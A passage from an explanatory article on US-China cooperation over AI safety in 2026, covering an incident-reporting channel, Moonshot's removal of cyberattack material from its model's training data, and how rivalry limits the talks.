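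The ratings cover only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. The two countries can safely write a protocol together largely because it records what both already know, but it may do little good if nobody can check compliance. The ratings also depend on the judgement of 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might consider inspections much riskier than the table suggests.

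The two governments started with an incident channel, which is a protocol and therefore the safest kind of joint work. America's allies have gone further by testing models together, but the US government is unlikely to give Chinese testers access that it delayed even for the British.

### Moonshot removes cyberattack material

Developers in rival countries can also adopt similar practices without an agreement. In October 2026 Moonshot, one of the companies that American agencies had accused a month earlier, released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

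Removing material from the training data suits a company that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot did in November, because a filter on the developer's computers does nothing when people run the model on their own computers. The protection is limited, though, because anyone with enough computing power can train a published model on the missing material.

Anthropic had also tried to limit hacking with Fable 5, mainly through safeguards against misuse. The two companies therefore agree on which risk a safety standard should cover, but they share no threshold or test. Moonshot may also have had a commercial motive. In July, the Washington Examiner reported that the American government was considering restrictions on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. If Moonshot was trying to avoid such restrictions, the threat of exclusion made its model slightly safer, much as Nordhaus's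 tariff is meant to change behaviour. But the United States has not offered to keep its market open to models with less hacking ability, so other Chinese developers have little reason to copy Moonshot.

### A reason to talk, or a limit on the talks

Rivalry gives the two governments a reason to talk that they don't have with smaller countries, because each has the most to fear from an accident or misunderstanding involving the other's models. Trump's government has kept its distance from the UN's work on AI but agreed to an incident channel with its main competitor. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails for the same reason. If he meant it, American interest in the talks may fade as China catches up.

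Rivalry also seems to keep the talks shallow. In the published texts of 2026, the two governments promised to meet and to warn each other but avoided any commitment that would require them to reveal how their models work. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She would settle for narrower work, such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

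But rivalry cannot fully explain why the US-China texts contain so little, because each government has signed texts with its partners that contain just as little. The San Francisco Declaration sets no safety requirement for models, and neither does the agreement that founded WAICO. Trump's opposition to international regulation would limit an agreement with any country. Distrust of China better explains the refusal to share technical details.

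The incident channel will help show how much of the problem is distrust. Agreeing on a definition, a telephone number and a deadline would reveal almost nothing about either country's models, so fear of losing secrets is no reason for delay. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
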